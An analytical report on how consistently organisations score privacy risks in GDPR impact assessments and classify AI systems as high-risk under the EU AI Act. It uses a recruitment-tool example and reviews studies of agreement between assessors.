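One proposal is for organisations to pool their records of data breaches, because an assessor who has seen only one company's incidents has little evidence for estimating how likely a breach is.

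Severity ratings depend on whom the assessor has in mind. A consultant in the same focus groups observed that some people would never want others to know about a heart attack, while others wouldn't care. Wagner and Boiten (2018), in *Privacy Risk Assessment*, suggest rating the impact separately for a typical person and for the person who would suffer most. If assessors aren't told to do this, one may enter a 2 for the typical applicant and another a 5 for the worst case, and readers of the form won't be able to tell that the two scores describe different people.

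Wagner and Boiten also propose that assessors assume a motivated attacker exists and estimate only how easily that attacker could succeed. Assessors would then no longer disagree about attackers' motives, but they would give higher scores to data that nobody may want to steal.

### The same ratings under different methods

Assessors who agree on a risk's likelihood and severity can still reach different tiers, because controllers choose their own scales and cut-offs. In its template, the EDPB asks controllers to explain their likelihood and severity levels, which it says often number two to five, and the level of risk they accept. The next table applies four methods to three risks. The cut-offs are invented, but professionals described to Wairimu and colleagues the use of multiplication, three-level ratings and a focus on the worst case.

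| Method | Likelihood 3, severity 4 | Likelihood 2, severity 5 | Likelihood 5, severity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, high from 15 | 12, not high | 10, not high | 10, not high |
| Multiply, high from 10 | 12, high | 10, high | 10, high |
| Reduce to three levels, multiply, high from 6 | 6, high | 3, not high | 3, not high |
| Severity alone, high from 4 | High | High | Not high |

In the third method, ratings of 1 and 2 become 1, a rating of 3 becomes 2, and ratings of 4 and 5 become 3. No two methods give the same set of answers.

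The middle column matters most for the people affected, because multiplying gives a rare but devastating event a score of only 10, the same as a frequent nuisance. The EDPB notes in the template that a controller may have to treat a very severe risk as unacceptable however unlikely it is. A controller that relies on the score alone would miss this.

Multiplying the ratings also assumes that a severity of 4 is twice as bad as a 2, when the scale only ranks it as worse. Wagner and Boiten point out that such scales have no unit, which makes adding or comparing the results "fundamentally dubious". They find that NIST, the US standards institute, avoids the multiplication in its guidance by using a table, but leaves the ratings vague. A "significant" financial loss counts as a moderate impact and a "major" one as a high impact, and assessors have to decide which word fits.

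Methods differ in what they count as severity, too. Wagner and Boiten describe a ranking of web privacy risks by the security group OWASP that averages five kinds of impact, each rated 1 to 3. Two of the five concern harm to the organisation. If a risk is devastating to people's freedoms (3) but limited in every other respect (1), its average is 1.4, close to the bottom of the scale. In older guidance from the French regulator, CNIL, severity rose with how easily someone could identify the people in the data. Another assessor might count identifiability under likelihood, so replacing names with codes would lower the likelihood rating instead of the severity rating.

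Finally, the controller chooses how to combine the scores of several risks. If it uses the highest score, a project with one risk at 16 is rated high, while a project with five risks at 12 is not. If it uses the average, a project with one risk at 16 and four at 4 scores 6.4 and is not rated high, despite the serious risk.

### Credit for planned safeguards

A DPIA is supposed to be done before the processing starts, so many safeguards are still only planned when the controller scores them. Suppose the retailer plans to have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked CVs every week, and expects this to lower the likelihood of unfair rejection from 4 to 2. With full credit for the plan, the score falls from 16 to 8. With half the credit it falls to 12, and with none it stays at 16. The retailer's duty to consult therefore depends on how much credit it gives a safeguard it has not yet put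 in place.

The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) distinguishes between planned, partially implemented and implemented safeguards. A planned safeguard has been identified but not deployed. A partially implemented one lacks important parts. An implemented one works in the live system, and the controller has evidence that it does. Controllers record the state of each safeguard, so a reader can at least see what a low score is based on. They can also approve a project on condition that certain things happen first, which seems the most sensible way to treat a planned safeguard. Controllers still decide how many points a planned safeguard should take off the score.

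Giving no credit for planned safeguards would be too strict, since many well-designed projects would go to the regulator merely because nobody had built them yet. But full credit assumes that somebody will check that the safeguards are put in place. When Wairimu and colleagues asked professionals how they verify this, several said they follow up, while others could see little or nothing of what happened after the assessment. A data governance manager in Brazil described projects that went ahead while work on the safeguards continued and the organisation accepted the risk.

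The controller also has an incentive to score risk low, because a project that scores 12 can start while one that scores 16 has to wait for an authority. One Dutch adviser in the interviews wanted a binding time limit for consultations because staff shortages at the authorities cause long delays. This doesn't show that anyone lowers a score to avoid delay, but it does give controllers a reason to choose 3 when a rating could reasonably be 3 or 4.

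### Home-made methods

The GDPR prescribes no method for scoring risk. *Towards a Transparent and Systematic Approach to Conducting Risk Assessment* (Nwankwo, 2021) found that most guides published by data protection authorities lack clear criteria for rating likelihood and severity or for measuring the level of risk. It argues for a uniform procedure based on ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management.

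In a survey by Hansen and colleagues, 55% of respondents said they use a self-developed tool for data protection impact assessments, 10% use a template they have adapted, and 17% use a ready-made template unchanged. Of the 26 professionals interviewed later, 14 had developed their own methods, for internal use or for clients, and three said the method depends on the organisation they are working for. A consultant who switches methods between clients could give the same risk two different tiers even if her own judgement of it stayed the same.

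Software doesn't necessarily make ratings more consistent. One participant said that commercial tools can reduce the influence of an individual's experience, while another complained that the high, medium and low ratings the tools produce are still subjective. Both can be right, because even when a tool applies the same formula for everyone, the result depends on the ratings people enter.

Most organisations also seem to lack a way of catching a poor rating. Twelve of the 26 professionals had no explicit criteria for whether a finished assessment was good enough. Others judged it by whether it was complete, but a complete form can still contain the wrong numbers. In Hansen and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents called the results of their organisation's DPIAs good or very good, and only one rated them as poor. Without a second assessor or a known answer, organisations have little to check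 those opinions against.

These complaints predate the GDPR's first years of enforcement. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of DPIAs and similar privacy assessments in practice. One recurring criticism was that the result depends on the assessor's skill and experience, which the review takes from interviews with Dutch data protection officers published in 2017. The review also reports "inconsistent" conduct of assessments, but by this it mostly means missing procedures and unclear responsibilities. Organisations with these problems could still give the same risk ratings as each other.

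Only four of the 45 studies used surveys, and most of the others relied on case studies, interviews or focus groups. These methods can show that assessors find the ratings subjective, but not how far apart their ratings are. Hansen, Wairimu, Zarrabi and their colleagues didn't ask several assessors to score the same file either, so their results can't be used to calculate a kappa or an alpha for agreement between assessors.

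An identical-case test would not be hard to design. Researchers could send the retailer's file to twenty organisations and ask each for the criteria it thinks are met, its likelihood and severity ratings before and after safeguards, and its final decision. The intermediate answers would matter as much as the decision because they would show where the organisations diverge. If the ratings agreed but the decisions didn't, the organisations would be using different cut-offs, and a regulator could fix that by setting a single one. If the likelihood ratings varied widely, organisations would instead need shared incident data or worked examples.

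### Several assessments of one product

Cloud software provides a rougher test of consistency, because many schools and public bodies use the same products and each must assess its own use. A Dutch privacy adviser told Wairimu and colleagues about "umbrella DPIAs", which examine a cloud provider's product without naming any organisation as controller. The assessors identify the risks all customers share and propose safeguards. They can then negotiate with the provider without exposing any one customer to a fine.

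Large vendors also supply assessments of their own products for customers to build on. A data protection specialist in Turkey had received some comprehensive ones and some unacceptable ones, and a consultant in the United States thought vendors often made them vague on purpose.

Shared assessments save work and probably make customers' risk tiers more consistent. But if a shared assessment omits a risk, everyone who relies on it is likely to overlook that risk.

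Independent assessments of the same product would be more informative, but only if the assessors looked at the same version, settings and contract. The provider may have changed the product after the first assessment, perhaps because of it. The users also matter, since pupils are more vulnerable than civil servants.

Joint controllers, meaning organisations that decide together how to use the data, could provide a closer match. One respondent told Hansen and colleagues that each joint controller carries out its own DPIA. That produces two assessments of the same processing at about the same time, and a researcher who obtained both could see where they differ. However, they would be difficult to obtain. Only 7% of respondents said their organisation publishes its DPIA results, and 41% said theirs shares them with outside parties on request, which helps only someone who knows that the DPIA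 exists.

### A common form, and perhaps a common method

The EDPB adopted its template in March 2026 to make DPIAs easier to complete and more alike across Europe. It gives controllers fixed fields for the purpose of the processing, the data, the safeguards, the risks before and after further safeguards, and the final decision. According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), using the template is voluntary, and controllers may keep their preferred method of risk analysis.

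The template should make differences between controllers easier to find. If two controllers both write down what a likelihood of 3 means and which scores they accept, a reader can tell whether they disagree about the risk or only about the scale. But the template does little to remove the differences, because it lists the nine criteria as boxes to tick, with no indication of how many are enough. Controllers also fill it in only after deciding to carry out a DPIA, so it leaves no comparable record of the projects they screened out, where a wrong tier is hardest to notice.

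The EDPB recommends a method for scoring risk but does not require it. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the method multiplies likelihood by severity, using scales such as low, medium and high. Controllers also note "modulating factors" that raise or lower a risk, such as a very large number of people or sensitive data. This can lead assessors to count the same factor twice. Wagner and Boiten treat both factors as components of impact, so an assessor who follows them has already included the number of people in the severity rating. If that assessor then raises the risk level because many people are affected, the result will be higher than that of a colleague who counted them once.

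The public consultation on the template ran until 9 June 2026. Afterwards, all national authorities are to adopt it, either as their only standard or as a "meta-template" that their own forms must align with. In October 2026, Wairimu and colleagues still cited the consultation version. They call the template a starting point for harmonisation, but doubt that a common form will stop professionals from interpreting risks differently.

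The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would replace the national lists with EU-wide lists of processing that does and doesn't need a DPIA. The EDPB would also draw up a common template and method. According to the law firm Matheson, the Commission would review these and then adopt them in an implementing act. As of April 2026, it was uncertain whether the final regulation would include these provisions.

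An external DPO in France told Wairimu and colleagues that the EU should have a single method and a single list of processing that requires a DPIA. The list would end the differences between countries, and the method could set the scales, the cut-off and the credit for planned safeguards. A shared method would settle whether the retailer's score of 12 counts as high. The retailer's head of recruitment and DPO would still have to agree on whether the likelihood is 3 or 4, and they would need worked examples or data on how often such software rejects people unfairly.

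## How the EU AI Act's high-risk test works

In a DPIA, each organisation can choose its own scales and cut-offs. The AI Act relies on legal categories instead. A provider classifies its system by answering a series of questions, and one answer can be enough to change the tier:

1. Is it an AI system?
2. What does the provider intend it for?
3. Does the Act ban the practice?
4. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one (Article 6(1) and Annex I)?
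5. Does it have a listed use (Article 6(2) and Annex III)?
6. If it has a listed use, does the Article 6(3) exception remove it from the high-risk tier?

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, an online checklist for providers, follows nearly the same order. It leaves out the bans and adds a question about systems already on the market. Most of the detail on how to answer comes from draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026.

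Suppose a vendor sells a recruitment tool in three versions. The first reformats CVs, the second flags missing documents and the third ranks candidates.

### What counts as one AI system

The Act covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A CV reformatter that copies the fields of an application form into a fixed template infers nothing, so it would probably fall outside the Act. If it uses a language model to work out which lines of a free-form CV describe jobs, it is an AI system. Many products combine hand-written rules with a small learned component, and even careful vendors may disagree about whether these are AI systems.

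Whether a tool counts as an AI system under the Act doesn't depend on how much harm it could do. A ranking tool that awards five points for a degree and two for each year of experience, under rules a person wrote, may fall outside the Act altogether, even if it rejects the same applicants as a learned model would.

The vendor also has to decide whether a feature is a separate system. Under the European Commission's rule, modules count as one system if they jointly and materially influence a decision, and the same rule covers AI agents that act together. A component can keep its own exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not "structure or feed" outputs that materially influence a decision.

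An interview scheduler bundled with the ranking version would probably pass this test. The CV reformatter is a harder case, because the ranking module uses the reformatted CVs. One vendor might argue that the reformatter only supplies cleaner text, and another that a badly parsed CV ends up at the bottom of the list. If one company sells the reformatter and another the ranking module, the first may not know that its output is used for ranking.

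### The intended purpose

The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. If the manual describes the first version as a formatting tool but the website promises to "find your best candidates", the website's claim also counts and could make the tool high-risk without the vendor's engineers knowing.

Tools with many uses are the hardest to classify. A recruiter can paste fifty CVs into a general writing assistant and ask for the best five, even if the provider never mentioned recruitment. Under the European Commission's draft, if the provider presents such a tool as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use, the tool's purpose includes high-risk uses, especially feasible and foreseeable ones. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider promotes that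 use through its examples or product positioning.

Taken literally, this would make many general assistants high-risk unless their providers excluded the listed uses everywhere. It is also hard to reconcile with the Act's distinction between intended use and foreseeable misuse. If a provider has clearly excluded recruitment, a recruiter who uses the assistant to rank CVs is misusing it, and that misuse doesn't count towards the tier. If the provider hasn't mentioned recruitment, ranking CVs may count as part of the intended purpose. Providers of nearly identical assistants could therefore reach different tiers because of what they wrote, and they could also disagree about how many exclusions are enough to avoid the high-risk tier.

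The provider must assess a system before putting it on the market, but the system's purpose can change later. If the vendor adds a "match score" to the CV reformatter, it needs to assess the tool again. A customer that repurposes a tool for a high-risk use can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that no one may turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers therefore have a reason to write such an exclusion even if they expect customers to ignore it.

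### Banned practices

If the Act bans a practice, the provider doesn't need to ask whether the system is high-risk. The most relevant ban for employment is on emotion recognition in the workplace, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Emotion recognition here means inferring emotions from biometric data. The Commission's draft counts the way someone types as biometric data, but not the text they produce, so a vendor whose software analyses both would have to consider them separately.

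None of the three recruitment tools does anything of this kind, so all three go on to the next question.

### Regulated products and safety components

Article 6(1) applies to AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. These laws cover toys, lifts, medical devices, gas appliances and many other products. The system is high-risk only if the product also requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the rules.

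A component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component if the worst a fault could do is leave the house cold or increase the bill.

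Providers must use the AI Act's definition of "safety component", even if the product's safety law defines it differently. A product manager can assess the purpose route from the instructions for use, but the failure route needs an engineer who knows how the product can break. The draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure but gives no probability threshold. If the gas appliance has a separate mechanical cut-off, one provider may conclude that an AI fault could no longer hurt anyone, while another may worry that both could fail together.

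The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, changed these rules in July 2026, after the Commission had written its draft. It amended the definition of a safety component to require that the safety function be part of the component's intended purpose. It also excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of things like convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger "health and safety".

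That exception mentions only health and safety, while the main definition also mentions property. Suppose a fault in a heating controller could freeze the pipes and flood an empty house without putting anyone at risk. One provider could call the controller a safety component under the main definition, while another could call it a convenience feature under the exception because the fault would threaten only property.

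Organisations can also misread the condition on third-party assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside check by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet its rules. Under the Commission's draft, this choice doesn't affect the tier, but a toy maker that takes the option might conclude that its toy doesn't require a third-party assessment and so can't be high-risk. Under the amended Act, a product doesn't meet the condition if it needs the outside check only because of risks that don't affect health or safety, such as radio interference.

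Under the amendment, a safety component in a machine can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but most of the duties that apply to it will come from the EU's machinery rules instead of the Act. The Commission must amend those rules to provide equivalent protection.

Recruitment software isn't a product under any of these laws, so the vendor moves on to Annex III.

### Listed uses

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It gives an exhaustive list of specific uses within these areas, and a system can be high-risk under the annex only if it has one of those uses.

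The first employment use the Act lists is recruitment or selection, including placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Under the Commission's broad interpretation, recruitment runs from the search for possible applicants until someone is hired, and a system can evaluate candidates without deciding who gets the job. All three versions of the vendor's tool process job applications for recruiters, so each has a listed use, at least provisionally.

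Whether a system counts as high-risk depends partly on who controls it. The Commission's draft excludes a system that jobseekers use to rank vacancies for themselves, provided that only they see the results, but includes one that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to jobseekers, even though the matching could be identical. A job board that recommends vacancies to its users falls between these examples, and its lawyers could reasonably argue for either classification.

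### The Article 6(3) exception

A provider can exempt a system that has a listed use if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data or detecting duplicates.
- (b) It improves the result of a completed human activity, for example by polishing a text that someone has already written.
- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Checking a teacher's grading for inconsistencies is an example.
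- (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

The exception isn't available for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1).

The European Commission says that a system that meets a condition for exemption needs no separate risk assessment. But it also wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly, and in light of the principle that the system should not materially influence the decision. A provider that checks only whether its tool fits the words "procedural task" may therefore exempt more tools than one that also considers how the output affects decisions.

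Conditions (a) and (d) differ partly in timing. A preparatory task (d) comes before the assessment, while a narrow procedural task (a) can take place during it, and some tasks are both. Specialists can mix them up. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, illustrates the preparatory condition with a tool that writes job descriptions, which the Commission exempts as a narrow procedural task.

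Neither condition covers evaluation. Sorting documents into fixed folders is procedural, but a system that also labels them "useful" or "less useful" is evaluating them. Similarly, giving a caseworker the relevant legal provisions counts as preparatory, while recommending an outcome for the case does not. Outputs that look factual but contain a judgment are harder to classify. For example, a CV tool's report of "eight years of management experience" depends on a judgment about whether running a student society counts.

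The Commission's examples for condition (b) include systems that flag errors in finished human work, but it also says that an improvement should not change the legal or economic position of the people affected. Suppose a system finds that a recruiter added up the interview scores wrongly, and that the correct total gives the job to somebody else. Flagging the mistake fits the Commission's examples, but correcting it would change the candidates' legal or economic position.

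A system with a listed use is always high-risk when it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it needn't involve prediction or judgment about them.

A hiring system can profile people other than the applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for unusual patterns in a company's hiring decisions, which could meet condition (c), but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. That is profiling, so the system stays high-risk. A vendor thinking only about applicants could easily miss this.

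### Documenting the exemption

A provider that uses the exception must complete its written assessment before it puts the system on the market or into service. It must also still register the system, because lawmakers dropped the Commission's proposal to abolish this duty and shortened the required entry instead. The exception also frees the provider's customers from the high-risk duties, so an employer that buys an exempted tool relies on the provider's judgment.

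These duties apply only to providers that accept that their system has a listed use. A provider that decides at the previous step that its system has no such use doesn't have to document an exemption or register anything. The difference between the two cases can be small. The Commission writes that software displaying an applicant's unaltered employment history may fall outside the listed use, while software that puts degrees into standard categories may qualify for the exception. Two vendors with similar CV viewers could therefore both conclude "not high-risk", with only one having to document an exemption and register. Anyone who compared only the documented exemptions would miss the vendor that decided its system had no listed use.

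### Three versions of one recruitment tool

The table assumes that the vendor sells each version separately and that each uses a learned model.

| Question | Reformats CVs | Flags missing documents | Ranks candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banned practice? | No | No | No |
| Annex I product or safety component? | No | No | No |
| Listed use in Annex III? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
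| Condition for the exception? | Procedural or preparatory | Procedural | None |
| Profiling? | No | No | Yes |
| **Result** | **Not high-risk** | **Not high-risk** | **High-risk** |

The reformatter changes a CV's layout but not its content. The Commission counts changing the format or structure of data as a narrow procedural task, and describes converting application files as preparatory, so the vendor can cite either condition or both. The vendor's case weakens if the tool also summarises CVs, because a summary that leaves out a career break or calls someone "an experienced leader" affects how a recruiter sees the applicant.

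The draft's closest example to the version that flags missing documents is a visa application system that detects incomplete forms so that applicants can complete them, which may count as a narrow procedural task. The draft also exempts a recruitment tool that checks professional accreditations against official registers and refers any problems to staff. By analogy, the vendor can exempt a tool that detects a missing certificate and prompts the applicant to send it.

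The vendor would have a much weaker case if the tool moved incomplete applications to a folder that nobody opened, since it would then be filtering applicants. The case would also be weaker if the tool judged whether a reference was good enough, rather than only checking that the applicant had sent one. Two vendors might both advertise "document checking" for tools that do different things.

The ranking version meets none of the conditions for the exception. Ranking involves a value judgment, so it isn't a narrow procedural task, and it produces a specific evaluation of each person, so it isn't preparatory. It doesn't improve a completed human assessment or look for patterns in past ones. It also profiles applicants, because it uses their personal data to judge how well they would do a job, and profiling alone would rule out the exception. On the Commission's reading, two careful vendors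 have little room to disagree about this version.

### What the draft guidelines settle

Under the Commission's draft, the ranking version stays in the high-risk tier even if a recruiter makes every final decision, because having a person check the results does not change the system's intended purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the high-risk tier. If it also exempted a system from the tier, a provider could avoid all the other duties by promising human oversight.

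Human involvement can still help the vendor of the reformatter if recruiters open every file in the order it arrived and use the tool only to make reading easier. But the vendor has to describe how it intends recruiters to work, and its customers may work differently.

Freshfields expects the guidelines to reduce "interpretive flexibility" significantly. That seems right for cases close to one of the draft's examples, such as candidate ranking or interview scheduling. The draft guidelines are less helpful on how separable a module must be, or how much influence on a decision counts as material. Their guidance on safety components needs updating because it quotes a definition that lawmakers have since changed. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes along the supply chain, which should help with tools that customers adapt.

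The guidelines may still change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article from a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gives the same target. In September 2026, the Commission's checklist still directed providers to the draft. A provider that classifies its system from the draft should record which version it used, because a changed example could change the classification.

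### When the rules apply

The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for every use listed in Annex III, including recruitment and other workplace tools. For systems covered by Annex I, it delayed the rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Union attributes the delay to the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the bodies writing the harmonised standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The standards cover how to meet the high-risk tier's duties, so a provider couldn't use even a complete set to determine whether its system is high-risk.

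A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it makes a significant change to the design. Two identical ranking tools could therefore both be high-risk but have different duties because one vendor started selling earlier. Vendors that update their software often will also have to judge which updates count as significant changes.

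### A pyramid or a series of questions

Like the Commission, the European Parliament shows the Act as a four-level pyramid, in which the limited-risk level covers systems with transparency risks. The pyramid makes it easy to see that the Act concentrates on a small share of systems. It also suggests that every system has exactly one level.

Transparency duties can apply to a system whether or not it is high-risk. If an employer uses an avatar to interview applicants and score their answers, the scoring makes the system high-risk, and the Act also requires the provider to make sure applicants know they are talking to an AI system. The candidate-ranking tool has only the high-risk duties, since applicants never interact with it. A chatbot that tells applicants where to park has only the transparency duty, and the CV reformatter has neither. The pyramid has a level for each of these last three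 systems, but none for a system like the avatar that has both sets of duties.

A binary decision diagram, which consists of yes-or-no questions, can handle all four. The assessor checks whether the practice is banned, then whether the system is high-risk and, separately, whether any transparency duty applies. This fits Gil Gasiola's objection that limited risk is not a level. The diagram also matches the law more closely than the pyramid does, but it shows newcomers less clearly how few systems carry the heaviest duties. A defender of the pyramid could say that each system belongs at the highest level that applies to it. That would put the avatar in the right tier, but an assessor who stopped there could overlook the transparency duty.

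The choice also affects how researchers should measure agreement. If two assessors both label the avatar "high-risk" but only one notices the transparency duty, a study that records a single level will count this as full agreement. Recording the high-risk and transparency answers separately would show the difference. Researchers would also not have to decide how far apart "limited risk" and "high risk" are, as weighted kappa requires.

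## What studies of AI Act classification have found

Most of the research on how people classify systems under the AI Act predates the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, and some of it predates the Act itself. The most direct evidence on whether people agree in their classifications comes from a small experiment at Delft University of Technology, which used the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act.

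### The Delft experiment

For *Tough Decisions?* (2023), Hanif, Constantino and colleagues asked 16 people to sort short descriptions of AI systems into four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Seven had a legal background and nine a technical one. Several people rated each description, so this was an identical-case test, although the assessors were individuals rather than organisations.

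Four of the eight cases were "obvious", meaning that the draft itself covered them:

- a spam filter (minimal risk)
- a system that converses with people in place of a human (limited risk)
- emotion recognition for patients (high risk)
- remote biometric identification of political protesters (unacceptable risk)

The four "non-obvious" cases came from publications that had described them as difficult. They were a system that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going, a social robot for autistic children, speech transcription software, and a tool that scores the risk of reoffending.

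Each participant first classified four cases using only the text of the draft, then the other four with a 20-question decision tree. The researchers rotated the cases so that eight people rated each one without the tree and the other eight rated it with the tree. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| | Without the tree | With the tree |
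|---|---|---|
| Alpha, obvious cases, everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Technical background | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Alpha, non-obvious cases, everyone | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Legal background | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Technical background | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy, obvious cases, everyone | 66% | 72% |

Agreement was low even on the obvious cases, although participants had the rules. According to the longer journal version, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024), *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, the researchers sent everyone the relevant articles and annexes beforehand and gave them time to reread them just before starting.

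The tree seems to have helped people without legal training agree on the obvious cases. On the non-obvious cases, the whole group's agreement was barely above chance with the tree. Lawyers agreed with each other less when they used the tree, on both kinds of case. Hanif and colleagues suggest that the questions interfered with the lawyers' existing intuitions about the answer. People who knew the Act took significantly longer with the tree, while people who didn't know it were faster.

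The experiment is too small to show much about the tree's effect. Eight people rated each of four obvious cases, so the accuracy figures are based on 32 ratings without the tree and 32 with it. The improvement from 66% to 72% is a rise from 21 correct ratings to 23. Even if all the ratings were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 29. Each alpha for the whole group is also based on only four cases.

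Everyone used the tree in the second half of the session, when they already had some practice. The researchers acknowledge that this order could have affected the results. Nobody rated the same case both with and without the tree, so some of the difference may also come from who rated which cases with it.

The results for individual cases make the gain in accuracy less encouraging. In his master's thesis, Hanif (2023), in *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, gives percentages that correspond to these counts:

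| Obvious case | Correct without the tree | Correct with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Protesters (unacceptable) | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Patients' emotions (high) | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Conversing system (limited) | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Spam filter (minimal) | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

All of the improvement was in the two lower tiers. A change of one rating is negligible, but the results show no sign that the tree helped people recognise a high-risk system, the judgment that matters most for a provider's duties. With the tree, five of eight people put the one obvious high-risk case in the wrong tier.

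### How one question split the assessors

The social robot in the Delft study records the behaviour of autistic children to assist their treatment. Without the tree, most participants called it high-risk. They thought vulnerable children needed more protection than a transparency notice, but saw no reason to ban a system meant to help them.

The decision tree began with the question "Does it potentially cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values?" Participants who answered yes then considered whether the robot exploited a vulnerable group, and many of them ended at unacceptable risk. Those who answered no soon reached a question about whether the robot interacts with people, which it does, so they ended at limited risk. Before using the tree, the group had mostly agreed on high risk, the tier between these two.

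The decision tree's first question requires an overall verdict before the assessor has looked at any of the details. Two people can know the same facts about the robot and differ on whether its potential harm is "significant". Someone who answered no skipped the questions that could have led to the high-risk tier. The Act instead lists banned practices and high-risk uses, and a provider checks the system against them.

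Similarly, several participants classed the system that recognises patients' emotions as limited risk because they decided that a tool meant to help patients would do no significant harm. According to Hanif, most of them said afterwards that they hadn't fully considered the possible harm.

On the other three non-obvious cases, the pattern of answers was similar with and without the decision tree, so much of the fall in alpha from 0.23 to 0.09 seems to come from the robot case. A tree with a different first question might have done better, so the result casts doubt on this tree's first question rather than on decision trees in general.

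The descriptions were also very short, so participants had to fill in missing facts. One lawyer said the reoffending tool's tier depended on whether it used biometric data, which the description didn't mention. Most participants agreed that this tool was unacceptable, although the researchers' reference answer was high-risk. That answer may be out of date, because the final Act bans some uses of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime.

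One participant with a technical background put the transcription software in the unacceptable tier because he believed all AI poses significant risks to people. With only eight ratings per case, a single unusual view can noticeably lower alpha.

### Practitioners and their own systems

Schnitzer and colleagues studied a situation closer to real self-assignment, in which 78 employees of one large company classified systems they worked on. The study used the final text of the Act and a web-based decision tree that started with the Act's scope and its definition of an AI system.

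In the first phase, 11 practitioners each classified one real system by video call while at least two researchers watched. The systems included automatic heating and ventilation control, software that looks for fights in CCTV footage from trains, and a program that checks the text of service descriptions for procurement. In the second phase, 67 people used the classification tool on their own. The tool recorded how long they spent on each question and which help buttons they clicked, and they filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

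In the first phase, the terms "AI system", "safety component", "direct interaction" and "synthetically generated content" misled participants. The Delft tree also caused difficulty over interaction. One legal participant classified the spam filter as limited-risk after reading a question about whether the system was meant to interact with people.

Participants confused possible misuse with intended use mainly when answering the question about banned practices. Schnitzer and colleagues attribute this to the wording of Article 5, which describes actions and their outcomes more than types of system. For instance, the owner of the train software might imagine an operator using it to track a particular passenger and answer as if that were its purpose, while a colleague who thought only about detecting fights would answer differently.

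In the second phase, 21 of the 67 participants reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine singled out the question about product safety law and third-party assessment. To answer it, an assessor may need to know the scope and procedures of several laws besides the AI Act, which most product teams cannot be expected to know.

People opened definitions and worked examples more than any other help. References to the legal text were the least useful. Only six people opened the contact details for an expert, although people rated access to one highest in the questionnaire. The researchers' explanation is that an expert is very helpful when needed and irrelevant otherwise. But people who misread a term without noticing have no reason to contact an expert, so low use doesn't show that few people needed one.

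The study can't show how often assessors agree because each system had only one assessor. The researchers also had no independent set of correct answers. They conclude that the tool's support led to "more consistent classification outcomes", but they measured confidence, opinions and clicks, and had no comparison group without the support. In the first phase, only half of those who answered the follow-up questions felt confident classifying a system with the tool alone.

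With a small change to its design, the study could have measured agreement, at least within the company. Two people who know the same product could have classified it separately before discussing it.

### How many systems are high-risk

Other researchers have counted how many systems in a collection fall into each tier. Three such counts, all from Germany, give quite different results.

In March 2023, appliedAI, an initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. Working from three drafts of the Act, it tried to classify 106 systems used in company departments such as marketing, accounting and human resources. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, found one system that might be prohibited, and could not decide on the remaining 40%. The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

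In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) worked with experts in computer science and law to classify AI products and projects listed on the German platform Lernende Systeme. They reported that the Commission's 2021 draft would regulate about 30% of these products and projects, and that it was often unclear whether a provision applied.

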